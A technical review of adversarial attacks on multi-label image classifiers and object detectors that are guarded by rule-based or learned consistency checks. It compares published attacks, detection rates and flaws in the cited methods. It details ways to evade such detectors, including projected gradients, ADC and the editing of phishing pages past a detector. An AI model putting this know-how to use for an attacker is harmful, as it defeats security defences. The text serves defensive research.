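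Training on any of these sets made the network less accurate under attack than training on the correct rules. The check still helped considerably against the black-box attack, though slightly less than with correct rules. Melacci and colleagues explain that the rule score adds up all the violations, so the sound rules partly compensate for the faulty ones. The check also worked better on networks that had not been trained on the faulty rules.

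The loosened rules did the most harm, even though a loosened rule is true whenever the original is and only excludes fewer predictions. All four loosened rules had a species as their conclusion, so loosening them weakened the link between the attributes and the main classes. The false rules harmed the network less, and adding them was worse than altering existing rules.

White-box MKA did about as much damage with faulty rules as with correct ones, but the attacker had the same faulty rules as the defender. The experiment did not test an attacker who assumed the correct rules and would therefore be optimising a different score from the one the system checks.

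### Changing the threshold

Melacci and colleagues also multiplied the rejection threshold by powers of ten, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. Very low thresholds made the system reject many clean images, while very high ones let the attacks through. They consider their original threshold a good compromise. Because each step was a factor of ten, the test shows that the threshold is roughly right but not whether half or double the value would be better.

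Lowering the threshold can never reduce accuracy under attack, because every additional rejection counts as correct. Accuracy under attack is therefore informative only alongside the share of clean images that the system rejects.

### Comparison with Neural Rejection

Neural Rejection is an earlier defence that also needs no examples of attacks, but it doesn't use rules about labels. It replaces the network's output layer with a support vector machine, a classifier that compares the network's internal representation of an input with stored training examples. Its scores fall as the input moves away from those examples, and the system rejects the input if the highest score is too low.

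The next table compares the two defences on fine-tuned networks in the white-box setting:

| | Clean images | MKA | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ANIMALS** | | | | |
| Rule check | 92.7 | 39.3 | 36.8 | 90.0 |
| Rule check with rule training | 93.2 | 60.7 | 66.6 | 97.3 |
| Neural Rejection | 98.6 | 37.3 | 38.3 | 87.3 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| Rule check | 57.4 | 31.1 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
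| Rule check with rule training | 56.7 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 41.1 |
| Neural Rejection | 59.7 | 36.5 | 35.3 | 30.4 |

Without rule training, the two defenses are nearly tied under the attack that hurts each most, at 36.8% against 37.3% on ANIMALS and 31.1% against 30.4% on CIFAR-100. Rule training puts the rule check clearly ahead, but Melacci and colleagues did not combine rule training with Neural Rejection, so part of the advantage may come from the training alone. The rule check also refuses more clean images, which raises its scores under attack. A fairer comparison would set both thresholds to refuse the same share of clean images.

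### Stronger tests of similar defences

Sotgiu found that Neural Rejection looks stronger than it is when the attack uses a poor step size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was 82% under a standard attack that accounted for the defence, but 60% under a version that tried ten step sizes at every iteration. Trying more step sizes made little difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

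Pintor and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the rule check, tested a successor called Deep Neural Rejection, which examines several layers of the network. The original evaluation had left 75% accuracy. They found that its attack had stopped before converging and sometimes got stuck in the region where the system rejects inputs. With more iterations and an objective that steers away from this region, accuracy fell to 3%. APGD-CE left 2% without any adjustment, while APGD with a loss that measures logit differences relative to their spread, as targeted APGD does, left 20%. The gap between the two APGD losses was even larger for another detector in the study, at 3% and 68%. Each figure comes from only 100 test images, but the differences are too large to be chance.

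The pattern resembles the ANIMALS results, where the check stopped targeted APGD but not APGD-CE. The causes may differ. In Deep Neural Rejection, the relative loss becomes unstable far from the training data because all the scores are nearly equal there, and no similar effect is known for the rule check. Still, performing well against targeted APGD is weak evidence that a detector is robust.

Pintor and colleagues argue that an attack that ignores a detector actually targets a substitute, the same network without its detector. Such an attack may fool the substitute but fail against the full system. Targeted APGD did this on 77% of the images when tested on the fine-tuned ANIMALS network without rule training. Those failures are weak evidence of what an adaptive attacker could do.

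They also point out a flaw in AutoAttack that affects black-box tests. If it finds no adversarial example on the substitute model, it returns the original image, even though a partly successful perturbation might still have fooled the real target. This could inflate the black-box scores for the AutoAttack methods, especially Square, which rarely succeeded even with direct access to the target.

Pintor and colleagues did not test the rule check, and Sotgiu's 2023 thesis reprints the original results for it without new experiments. Sotgiu concludes that the defences in the thesis, including the rule check, help against adaptive white-box attackers only when the perturbations are small.

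## Choosing a coherent set of label changes before attacking

MKA adds a weighted rule score to its objective, so it searches for a coherent prediction while changing the pixels. Mahmood and Elhamifar instead use the rules before changing any pixels, to work out which other labels must change along with the target. They then attack that whole set, which they call the consistent target set. The attack contains no rule score, so the rules don't have to be differentiable. Their 2022 paper introduced the method, and their 2024 paper added a better way to protect the remaining labels.

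### Building the hierarchy from WordNet

The rules come from a hierarchy in which each label, except those at the top, has a broader parent label. WordNet is a convenient source because it groups words with the same meaning and links each group to broader and narrower terms. As Mahmood and Elhamifar describe it in 2024, and Mahmood and Elhamifar, in the *Supplementary Material* to that paper, the construction has four steps:

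1. Match each label to the WordNet meaning closest to the label's description, since many words have several meanings.
2. Follow the links to broader terms and add these terms as abstract labels.
3. Remove any added label that has only one parent and one child.
4. If a label has several possible parents, keep only the most similar one, according to a standard measure of how close two terms are in WordNet.

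This produced the 35-label version of PASCAL VOC described earlier and expanded NUS-WIDE from 80 labels to 116. For OpenImages, the hierarchy is the official one, which covers only 600 of the 9,600 labels.

The fourth step makes the hierarchy a tree, which simplifies the search but loses some true relations. In the PASCAL VOC tree, "bus" and "train" belong to "public transport", which is beside "vehicle" rather than under it. A prediction of "bus" without "vehicle" therefore counts as consistent.

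### Searching down and then up

The part of the PASCAL VOC tree under "vehicle" looks like this:

- vehicle
  - craft
    - airplane
    - boat
  - wheeled vehicle
    - bicycle
    - motor vehicle
      - car
      - motorbike

Suppose an attacker wants to switch off a label that the classifier currently predicts. The search first goes down the tree, where all of the target's active descendants must also go off. (In a hierarchy with multiple parents, a descendant may stay on if one of its parents is still active.) The search then goes up to the target's parent, which must go off unless another of the parent's children stays on. It repeats this test on each label above until one stays on.

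| Objects in the prediction | Target | Labels to switch off | Labels that stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | bicycle | bicycle, wheeled vehicle, vehicle | none |
| Bicycle and car | bicycle | bicycle | car, motor vehicle, wheeled vehicle, vehicle |
| Bicycle and car | car | car, motor vehicle | bicycle, wheeled vehicle, vehicle |
| Bicycle and car | wheeled vehicle | all five active labels | none |
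| Car and boat | car | car, motor vehicle, wheeled vehicle | boat, craft, vehicle |

The first two rows have the same target but need different sets of label changes, because the car in the second photograph still justifies the labels "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle". The attacker therefore has to run the search separately for each image. The search is fast, because its running time grows at most in proportion to the number of targets multiplied by the number of labels.

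The pseudocode in both papers doesn't quite follow this description. It never adds the target to the set, and it switches a parent off when fewer than two active children remain outside the set. That works for the target's own parent, because the target is still one of the children counted, but it fails further up the hierarchy. In the last row of the table, "craft" is the only active child of "vehicle" left outside the set, so the pseudocode switches "vehicle" off, and the resulting labels describe a boat that isn't a vehicle. A correct version starts with all the targets in the set and switches a parent off only when no active child remains outside it.

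The resulting set, which Mahmood and Elhamifar call minimal, is minimal only among sets that switch labels off. In the full PASCAL VOC tree, "vehicle" has two more labels above it, "conveyance" and "instrumentality", so hiding a lone bicycle takes five changes. Replacing the bicycle with a motorbike takes only three changes, switching "bicycle" off and "motorbike" and "motor vehicle" on.

The search also doesn't help the attacker add a label. To turn a motorbike into a cat, the attacker would have to switch on "cat" and every label above it. The hierarchy has no rule that a motorbike can't be a cat, so it doesn't require switching "motorbike" off.

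The first row of the table also shows that coherence is a weaker requirement here than in the rejection check of Melacci and colleagues. The attack leaves every label off, which satisfies the hierarchy, but their check would probably reject a prediction with no labels.

### Two conditions that amount to one

Mahmood and Elhamifar define a consistent prediction by two conditions:

- If a parent is on, at least one of its children is on.
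- If all the children of a parent are off, the parent is off.

For a parent P with children C₁ to C_n, the first condition, "P implies C₁ or … or C_n", is equivalent to the second, "not C₁ and … and not C_n implies not P", because the second is its contrapositive. Neither requires a parent label to be on when its child is on, so a prediction of "car" without "motor vehicle", "wheeled vehicle" or "vehicle" satisfies both.

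The usual condition runs in the opposite direction. *Leveraging Taxonomy and LLMs for Improved Multimodal Hierarchical Classification* (2025) describes it as requiring that a child be active only if its parent is. Mahmood and Elhamifar rely on this condition in their examples, where they treat "bicycle" without "wheeled vehicle" (2022) and "car" without "vehicle" (2024) as possible signs of an attack. The downward half of their search also needs it, because the stated conditions alone would let an attacker remove "vehicle" and leave "car" on.

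The difference is large even in the small tree above. Of the 512 possible combinations of its nine labels, 280 satisfy the stated conditions and 56 satisfy the usual condition. Only 32 satisfy both directions, one for each combination of the five concrete objects, because the objects then determine all the broader labels. The search as described produces predictions that satisfy both directions if it starts from one that does.

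It isn't clear which version of the definition the check in the experiments used. If it used the stated one, it would have failed to flag the prediction of "boat" without "vehicle". A defender who implements the stated definition literally would also accept a prediction of "cat" without "animal".

### Detection rates in 2022

Mahmood and Elhamifar compared four attacks in 2022. The target was one label, chosen at random from those the classifier had predicted. Two attacks targeted only that label, and two targeted the consistent target set. In each pair, one attack let the remaining labels change and the other tried to keep them fixed.

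The table gives the results, in percentages, for ML-GCN with a perturbation bound of 0.004 in the L∞ norm, which is about one brightness level on the 0–255 scale. "Detected" is the share of successful attacks that broke the hierarchy at least once. "Undetected success" is the share of all attacked images on which the target changed without the check detecting a violation.

| Labels to change | Other labels | PASCAL VOC: detected | PASCAL VOC: undetected success | NUS-WIDE: detected | NUS-WIDE: undetected success |
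|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | free | 71.9 | 28.1 | 95.2 | 4.8 |
| Target only | fixed | 94.9 | 5.1 | 84.2 | 15.5 |
| Consistent set | free | 45.0 | 55.0 | 84.3 | 15.7 |
| Consistent set | fixed | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.6 |

All four attacks changed the target on at least 97.7% of the images, so the differences between them come almost entirely from the check. Keeping the other labels fixed is the best choice on PASCAL VOC if the attacker has included the broader labels in the target, and the worst otherwise.

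A second check, limited to the labels around the target, helps explain the result in the third row. On PASCAL VOC, it detected 4.4% of the attacks that targeted the consistent set and left the other labels free, while the check on the whole hierarchy detected 45.0%. Nearly all the contradictions were therefore in other parts of the tree. In one example, an attack on "boat" also turned off "person" but left "organism" on.

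The pattern was the same on two other networks, where the last attack again went completely undetected and changed the target on 93% to 99% of images. The plain attack on the target was easier to detect on ML-GCN than on the other two networks. Mahmood and Elhamifar attribute this to ML-GCN's design, which explicitly learns relations between labels.

A detection rate of exactly zero also depends on the clean predictions, because the last attack leaves the unrelated labels unchanged and any existing contradiction among them would remain. Mahmood and Elhamifar don't report how often clean photographs fail the check. Without that figure, the 94.9% in the second row doesn't show that the check would be usable as a defence.

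### Two losses that pull in opposite directions

The successful attack of 2022 still adds two goals together, and on OpenImages, as described earlier, such goals tend to conflict. Let L_T be the loss on the labels to change and L_R the loss on the rest. The attacker wants to raise L_T without raising L_R, and the 2022 attack does this by maximising L_T − λL_R with λ = 1. If g_T and g_R are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the pixels, the steepest direction for this objective is

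g_T − λg_R.

The two goals conflict when the pixel changes that raise L_T also raise L_R. This conflict was nearly as strong as possible for most OpenImages photographs. The gradient for the remaining labels also grows with their number, so with thousands of labels it can outweigh the gradient for the target.

The sum also asks for more than the attacker needs. Lowering L_R makes the classifier more confident about labels that were already as the attacker wanted them. The 2024 attack only requires L_R to stay the same:

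L_R(x + e) = L_R(x),

where e is the perturbation. For a small e, the left side is approximately L_R(x) + g_R · e, so the requirement becomes

g_R · e = 0.

In other words, the perturbation must be at right angles to g_R. To find the best such direction, split g_T into a part along g_R and a remainder, and keep the remainder:

d = g_T − [(g_T · g_R) / (g_R · g_R)] g_R.

Taking the dot product of both sides with g_R gives g_R · d = g_R · g_T − g_T · g_R = 0, so d satisfies the requirement. It is also the best direction for a given Euclidean step length. Any permitted e is orthogonal to g_R, so g_T · e equals d · e, which is largest when e points along d.

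Take an image with two pixels, where g_T = (2, 1) and g_R = (1, 0). Raising the first pixel helps to change the target labels but disturbs the others, while the second pixel affects only the target labels. The formula gives

d = (2, 1) − (2/1)(1, 0) = (0, 1),

so the attack changes only the second pixel. The next table compares this with other directions, all scaled to length 1:

| Direction before scaling | Change in L_T | Change in L_R |
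|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), target gradient alone | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| (1, 1), sum with λ = 1 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1), projection | 1.00 | 0 |
| (−1, 1), sum with λ = 3 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Projection gives up more than half of the progress on the target to keep the other labels unchanged. A sum with λ = 2 would give the same direction. In general, projection is a weighted sum whose weight the attack recalculates at every step. The benefit of recalculating is clearest when g_R is large. If g_R were (10, 0), the projected direction would still be (0, 1), but the sum with λ = 1 would be (−8, 1), which would move the target labels the wrong way.

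The constraint applies to the total loss on the other labels, so the loss on one label can rise while the loss on another falls. The constraint is also only a local approximation, which the attack updates by computing new gradients at each step. For both reasons, some unrelated labels can still flip.

### From the formula to the attack

The sign convention matters to anyone who implements the method. Mahmood and Elhamifar report that the two gradients are negatively correlated, but with the losses defined as above, the conflict appears as a positive product (2 in the example). Their description fits if they compare the gradients of the two terms that the attack minimises, −L_T and L_R. In the example, these gradients are (−2, −1) and (1, 0), with a cosine of −0.89.

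The choice of convention affects whether the attack projects, but not the projected direction. The attack projects only when the cosine is at or below a threshold (−0.85 for OpenImages). Otherwise, it scales both gradients to length 1 and adds them. Raising the threshold made more attacks succeed coherently, up to about −0.8, but also flipped more unrelated labels.

The second detail is that the attack takes the signs of g_T before projecting, because the bound is on the L∞ norm. In the example, the signs are (1, 1) and the projection is again (0, 1). With other gradients, this order can lower L_T, which the attack is meant to raise. If g_T = (10, 1) and g_R = (2, 1), projecting the signs gives (−0.2, 0.4), which lowers L_T by 1.6. Projecting g_T itself gives (1.6, −3.2), which raises L_T. Such decreases are probably uncommon on real images, since the attack's success rates are high.

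### Results with up to 9,600 labels

With a bound of 0.01 and one target label, the 2024 attack on ML-GCN changed the target and left a coherent prediction on 99.4% of PASCAL VOC images and 95.8% of NUS-WIDE images. With three targets, it succeeded on 97.9% and 87.8%, while the plain attack on the targets alone succeeded on 71.4% and 31.2%. The 2024 attack was somewhat weaker on a third network, ML-Decoder, where it succeeded on 84.9% of NUS-WIDE images with one target.

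The two papers' baseline results don't agree. On PASCAL VOC with ML-GCN, the attack that changes one target label and holds the others fixed left 68.9% of predictions coherent in the 2024 paper but only 5.1% undetected in the 2022 paper. The experiments used different bounds and chose their targets differently, but neither paper explains such a large gap, so results are comparable only within each paper.

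The most informative experiment is an ablation on OpenImages, where three attacks used the same consistent target sets and differed only in how they treated the other labels. The perturbation bound was 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. The first three result columns give the percentage of images with a changed target and a coherent prediction. The last column gives the percentage of unrelated labels that flipped in successful attacks.

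| Treatment of other labels | 1 target | 3 targets | 5 targets | Unrelated flips, 5 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 99.7 | 87.6 | 82.1 | 0.88 |
| Fixed by a sum of losses | 90.9 | 19.5 | 8.8 | 0.02 |
| Fixed by projection | 99.6 | 87.6 | 82.0 | 0.06 |

The sum of losses succeeded on 99.6% of NUS-WIDE images in 2022, but here its success rate falls sharply as the number of targets grows. With five targets, it changed all of them on only 10.1% of images.

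Projection hardly improves coherence over leaving the other labels free, except with two targets (93.8% against 77.9%). The choice of labels accounts for most of the coherence, and projection mainly limits side effects. With five targets, it reduces unrelated label flips from roughly 84 per image to about 6. These flips matter less to the check than one might expect, because about 9,000 of the labels are outside the hierarchy and cannot contradict anything. An observer who saw 84 unexpected labels change would still have reason to be suspicious.

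The results also vary widely around these averages. The 82.0% average for projection with five targets has a standard deviation of 25.9 points across the sampled target sets, so some combinations of labels are much harder to attack than others.

### A stricter test by other researchers

Tondi and colleagues compared the 2024 attack with their own method, JMA, on a different network for NUS-WIDE. They gave both attacks two kinds of coherent target. Mahmood and Elhamifar's attack succeeded on 20% of images when the target was a complete list of labels taken from the training data, and on 48% when the target was to remove every label. JMA succeeded on all images in both tests, with smaller average perturbations.

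The low figures are partly due to a stricter definition of success, which required every predicted label to match the target. Mahmood and Elhamifar's attack got 95.7% and 97.1% of the labels right in the two tests, leaving an average of two or three wrong labels per image. In their own experiments, a few unrelated flipped labels didn't count as failure if the prediction was coherent.

The test also left out the search, because Tondi and colleagues supplied coherent targets. It therefore compares only the two optimisers, and suggests that an attacker could do better by computing the consistent target set first and then using JMA to reach it. However, JMA takes more computation, because it needs a separate gradient for every label at each step, while projection needs only two gradients regardless of the number of labels.

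### The same conflict in attacks on detectors

An attacker who faces a separate detector has a similar problem, because the altered image must fool both the classifier and the detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, studied this case for ordinary single-label classifiers. Earlier attacks minimised

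classifier loss + λ · detector score.

They argue that this wastes part of the permitted perturbation. For example, the attack may push the detector score far lower than necessary while the classifier still labels the image correctly. There may be no single λ that avoids this, because the same weight has to suit both the beginning of the attack, when the image is still correctly classified, and the end.

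Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, follows one gradient at each step instead of the sum. It uses the classifier's gradient if the classifier doesn't yet predict the attacker's chosen class, and the detector's gradient otherwise. This can make the attack alternate between the two goals, with each step undoing the last. Their second remedy, orthogonal gradient descent, chooses the gradient in the same way but removes the part that lies along the other gradient before taking the step. Mahmood and Elhamifar project only the gradient for the labels to change, whereas orthogonal gradient descent projects whichever gradient it chose for that step.

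The printed formula for the second remedy appears to have the projection reversed. With a classifier gradient of (2, 1) and a detector gradient of (1, 0), the usual reading of the notation gives (1.2, 0.6), which merely shortens the classifier's gradient. According to the accompanying text, the result should be perpendicular to the detector's gradient, which here means (0, 1). *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), a paper on training more robust detectors, repeats the formula.

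Bryniarski and colleagues tested the attacks on four published detectors, three with small CIFAR-10 photographs and one with ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier assigned to a randomly chosen wrong class and the detector accepted. The L∞ bound was 0.01, and the detectors' thresholds were set to reject 5% of clean images.

| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
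|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13 | 83.0 | 37.4 |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9 | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| Steganalysis | 3 | not run | 98.8 |

At a bound of 0.031, the orthogonal attack reached 100% on all four. But at the smaller bound, selective descent did more than twice as well against Dense Layer Analysis. This may be because projection also removes the shared part of two gradients that agree, which discards progress toward both goals. The threshold in Mahmood and Elhamifar's attack avoids this. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method to a new defence without adapting it.

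### Weighted sum, fixed label set or projection

An attacker can combine a fixed label set with either a weighted sum or projection, because the set determines which predictions to aim for and the other two determine how the attack pursues two goals at once. Mahmood and Elhamifar took this approach in 2022 and 2024.

| | Weighted sum | Fixed label set | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the rules | A rule score in the objective, as in MKA | A search before the attack | None of its own: it protects a second goal, such as the remaining labels |
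| What the attacker must supply | A weight that suits the whole attack | Rules that determine which labels must change | A second gradient at every step |
| Main weakness | One goal can crowd out the other | The chosen changes may not be the easiest | It holds the second goal steady only approximately |

Mahmood and Elhamifar's 2025 work on reusable perturbations returned to a weighted sum, without a hierarchy, which trades one goal against the other. Doubling the weight on the other labels reduced the share of them that flipped from 8.3% to 6.6%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 85.5%. The penalty is zero as long as a label stays on its original side of the threshold, so it doesn't reward making the other labels more certain.

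An attack can also adjust the weights as it runs. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) does this for networks that perform several tasks, to harm one task without harming the rest. If the loss on a protected task rises, the attack penalises further increases. It sets a separate limit for each task, because a limit on the total would allow worse performance on one task to be offset by better performance on another.

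A fixed label set works well for a hierarchy because removing an object mostly determines which broader labels must also be removed. Many of the ANIMALS rules leave a choice, such as between switching off "bird" and "good flier" in the earlier albatross example. A search for a label set would have to fix this choice before it is clear which option takes the smaller perturbation, whereas the gradient of a rule score indicates which label is easier to change near the current image.

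The rule score also depends on how uncertain each label is, whereas an attack with a fixed set of label changes only has to put each label on the intended side of 0.5. If "bicycle", "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" all end at 0.45, the prediction counts as blank and passes the hierarchy check. The rule "every bicycle is a wheeled vehicle" still has a penalty of 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25, and many such penalties could push the rule score above a rejection threshold. An attacker facing that kind of check would have to move the labels further from 0.5. Neither Melacci and colleagues nor Mahmood and Elhamifar tested the other group's attack against their own check.

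## Consistency checks learned from data, and attackers who lack the rules

The rejection check of Melacci and colleagues and the label hierarchy of Mahmood and Elhamifar both start from handwritten rules. A defender can instead train a network on ordinary photographs to learn what normally appears together. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built such a context check for object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it.

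Their main example is a stop sign at a road crossing. Stickers on the sign can make a detector label it a speed limit sign, but speed limit signs rarely stand next to zebra crossings. No logical rule forbids the combination, so the check has to measure how unusual a scene is.

### Learning what normally surrounds an object

The check protects Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region. Li and colleagues use four kinds of context for each region:

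- **The same object.** Several regions often cover one object and should get the same label.
- **Other objects.** Some objects tend to appear together, in typical positions and relative sizes.
- **The background.** Boats are usually on water.
- **The whole scene.** The image as a whole makes some objects more likely than others.

The system starts with a list of numbers describing a region's appearance, then updates it with information from the other regions and the whole image. The components that make these updates contain gates, which are numbers that control how much of the old description to keep and how much new information to add. The region's context profile consists of the original description and the gate values, which record how the surroundings changed that description.

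Each class has its own autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal profiles of one class reconstructs similar profiles well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the detector assigns class c to a region with profile f, the check computes the reconstruction error

e = distance between f and A_c(f),

where A_c is the autoencoder for class c. It flags the region if e is above a threshold. The misread stop sign therefore goes to the autoencoder for speed limit signs, which reconstructs it badly because its training profiles rarely included a zebra crossing. Like the rule-based check, this one needs no examples of attacks.

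Li and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random attacked region has a higher error than a random clean one (0.5 is no better than guessing). For digital attacks that change an object's label, the AUC was 0.94 on PASCAL VOC and 0.96 on COCO, a larger collection with 80 kinds of object. A simpler check, based only on how often objects appear together, reached 0.68 and 0.61.

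Much of this performance doesn't depend on the gates. With only the descriptions of the regions, the AUC was still 0.87 and 0.90, although these descriptions already contain some information about the surroundings. The gates matter most when false alarms must be rare. In a test, the full check caught 54% of 1,000 attacked stop signs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 33% without the gates. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 89%, compared with 83% without them.

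The attackers in these tests knew the detector's weights but did not try to evade the check. They also changed only one object or background area per image, so the check could use the rest of the scene to detect the attack.

### The three stages of ADC

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, tested an attacker who does try to evade the check. Their team included several of the researchers who had designed it. The attack has the same two goals as MKA, with the reconstruction error in place of the rule score:

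classification loss + α · total reconstruction error.

Yin and colleagues give two reasons why an attacker can't minimise this sum directly. First, the predicted label determines which autoencoder applies, so the second term can jump when the label changes. Second, the autoencoders may be separate from the detector, so that gradients don't pass from one to the other. They therefore split the problem into three stages:

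1. **Change the label.** The attack alters the pixels until the detector gives the chosen object the false label, while trying to keep the labels of the other objects.
2. **Find acceptable profiles.** The attack leaves the image alone and adjusts the numbers in the context profiles so that the autoencoders for the current labels reconstruct them better.
3. **Match the profiles.** The attack alters the pixels again so that the detector produces both the false label and profiles close to those from the second stage.

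Stage 1 took ten iterations and the other two took one each. The total change to any pixel value was at most 10 levels on the 0–255 scale. (The printed pseudocode returns the image from stage 1, which is presumably a slip.)

The second obstacle seems practical rather than fundamental. Stage 2 uses the gradient of the error with respect to the profiles, and stage 3 uses the gradients of the profiles with respect to the pixels. An attacker with full access could combine them with the chain rule to get the missing gradient. The first reason is harder to avoid, but it matters less once stage 1 has determined the labels.

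### What ADC achieved

The next table compares ADC with a standard attack that only tries to fool the detector. "Evaded" is the share of successful attacks that the check missed, and "both" is the product of the two preceding columns. All figures are percentages.

| Goal | Standard: fooled | Standard: evaded | Standard: both | ADC: fooled | ADC: evaded | ADC: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PASCAL VOC** | | | | | | |
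| Change a label | 97.0 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 88.6 | 90.5 | 80.2 |
| Hide an object | 98.6 | 30.1 | 29.7 | 98.6 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| Add a false object | 90.5 | 43.6 | 39.5 | 68.2 | 96.4 | 65.7 |
| **COCO** | | | | | | |
| Change a label | 93.1 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 72.7 |
| Hide an object | 97.3 | 11.2 | 10.9 | 90.8 | 75.5 | 68.6 |
| Add a false object | 78.1 | 19.4 | 15.1 | 66.4 | 86.1 | 57.1 |

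When changing a label on PASCAL VOC, the attacker loses about 8 points in fooling rate and gains about 71 points in evasion rate, so the share of fully successful attacks roughly quadruples. Yin and colleagues set the threshold so that the check flags 10% of clean images and passes about 90%. With an evasion rate of 90.5%, these attacks pass about as often as clean images, so the check no longer distinguishes between them.

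Unlike the published tests of MKA, this experiment ran attacks with and without the evasion goal against the same network and check. ADC takes two extra iterations, but the standard attack already fooled the detector nearly every time, so the extra iterations alone are unlikely to explain the gain.

Two results suggest that the attack works by changing the surroundings as well as the object. When Yin and colleagues let it alter only the target object's pixels, the fooling rate for changing a label on PASCAL VOC fell from 88.6% to 66.7%, while the evasion rate barely changed. On COCO, attacks also tended to succeed less often in images with more objects. Yin and colleagues suspect that a false label is harder to make consistent with many other objects. The decision rule may also contribute, because a single region above the threshold flags the whole image.

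In one example, the attacker made the detector label a parked car as a TV monitor, as intended, but the detector also reported a table in the car park where there was only background. In another, it labelled a car as a bicycle and reported a nonexistent person on top of it. The attacker had not asked for the table or the person. They appeared because the attacker was aiming for profiles typical of monitors and bicycles, and monitors often stand on tables. These side effects fool the context check, but a person reading the list of detected objects might well wonder about a table in a car park.

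### Attackers who don't know the rules

Melacci and colleagues argue that a defender's rules are often hidden from the attacker, and their check stopped many more attacks when the attacker didn't account for the rules. But an attacker who can't see the defence may still be able to build a good imitation of it.

Yin and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knows the design of the context check but not its parameters or training data. The attacker trains a substitute detector and substitute autoencoders on similar photographs, runs ADC on them, and uses the resulting images against the real system. When the goal was to change a label on PASCAL VOC, 88.1% of the attacks fooled the real detector and 92.3% of those evaded the check, about the same as with full knowledge. When the gowas to hide an object, the share of attacks that both fooled the detector and evaded the check fell from 86.0%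 with full knowledge to 73.9%.

These figures need some caution. The paper lists the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images as both the real system's training data and the test set for the experiments. If both are right, the real system had been trained on the clean versions of the attacked images. The substitute also shared the real system's architecture and list of classes, which a real attacker may have to guess.

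An attacker may not need a substitute for the rules when they come from a label hierarchy, because anyone can download the hierarchies that Mahmood and Elhamifar used. The attributes that a particular defender uses to recognise an albatross, the importance weights and the rejection threshold are harder to guess.

### Learning the rules from examples

Attackers can also extract rules from data, as Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) did for network traffic and phishing websites in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*. Their rules concern the input features rather than the predicted labels. For example, a UDP connection can't have TCP flags.

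They used a method by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, which starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes each rule that some real example breaks. The same method would work on labels. With "cat" and "animal", there are four possible rules that join two statements by "or":

| Candidate rule | A photograph that would delete it |
|---|---|
| cat or animal | a motorbike |
| cat or not animal | a dog |
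| not cat or not animal | a cat |
| not cat or animal | none |

The surviving rule means the same as "every cat is an animal". Three correctly labelled photographs are enough to find it, but one photograph labelled "cat" without "animal" would eliminate it. An attacker with incomplete labels, like those in the ANIMALS training set, would therefore need a method that tolerates missing labels. Learning too many rules is safer for the attacker than learning too few, because an extra rule makes the attack harder than necessary, while a missing rule can lead to rejection.

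Sheatsley and colleagues learned 5,330 rules for the network data and 1,995 for the phishing data. Up to 82% of the examples from projected gradient descent broke at least one rule. The researchers used a logic solver to repair these examples by changing a limited number of features. The model regained up to 34% of its accuracy, because many repaired examples no longer fooled it and the researchers counted those they could not repair as correctly classified. They concluded that rules make a domain naturally more robust.

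*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) contradicts this conclusion. Its attack adapts its step size to each type of feature and tries to change as few features as possible. On the phishing data, with rules learned by the same method, 87.6% of its examples both fooled the model and obeyed the rules, compared with at most 60% reported by Sheatsley and colleagues. Without access to the rules, the new attack still reached 77.7%, while an ordinary gradient attack reached 3.3%. An attacker who changes little therefore breaks few relations between features, even without knowing what those relations are.

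The learned rules were also easy to satisfy. In a test on bank records, Ben-Tov and colleagues found that rules from Valiant's method accepted 99.1% of genuine records but caught only 7.9% of those altered to break a known relation. (Sheatsley and colleagues had chosen the most permissive version to model the least restricted attacker.) A rule-mining method that tolerates a few exceptions in the data accepted 88.3% of the genuine records and caught 75.1% of the altered ones.

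Ben-Tov and colleagues used the attack to guide hand edits to 11 real phishing pages, and got up to about 55% of them past a detector without changing how they looked. Following even the better mined rules was no more effective than simply changing few features, because the rules missed subtle relations, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links on a page.

Other recent work on input rules still assumes that the attacker knows a lot. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) assumes full access to the classifier and the rules. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds that rules about network traffic greatly reduce the number of possible attacks, but the examples that remain valid often do more damage.

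### Using general knowledge of scenes

An attacker with no access to a detector can still estimate which objects usually appear together by counting them in public photographs. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses such counts to choose "helper objects". For instance, to make a detector label a bird as a table, the attack may also make it label a second bird as a chair and report another chair where there is none. The attack computes the perturbation on two known detectors and tries it on an unknown one, adding one helper at a time and stopping when the target label appears.

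The next table gives the share of PASCAL VOC images on which the unknown detector reported the false label, averaged over six detectors, with changes of at most 20 brightness levels:

| Labels to change | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Target object only | 28.9 |
| Target and helpers with random labels | 40.3 |
| Target and helpers that suit the target | 45.7 |

About two thirds of the gain came from helpers with random labels. Part of it may come from the extra attempts, since the attack could query the unknown detector up to six times. The suitable helpers added a further 5.4 points, which fits the idea that detectors use context. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that moves objects onto different backgrounds, treats dependence on context as a weakness and reports that varying the context during training helps reduce it.

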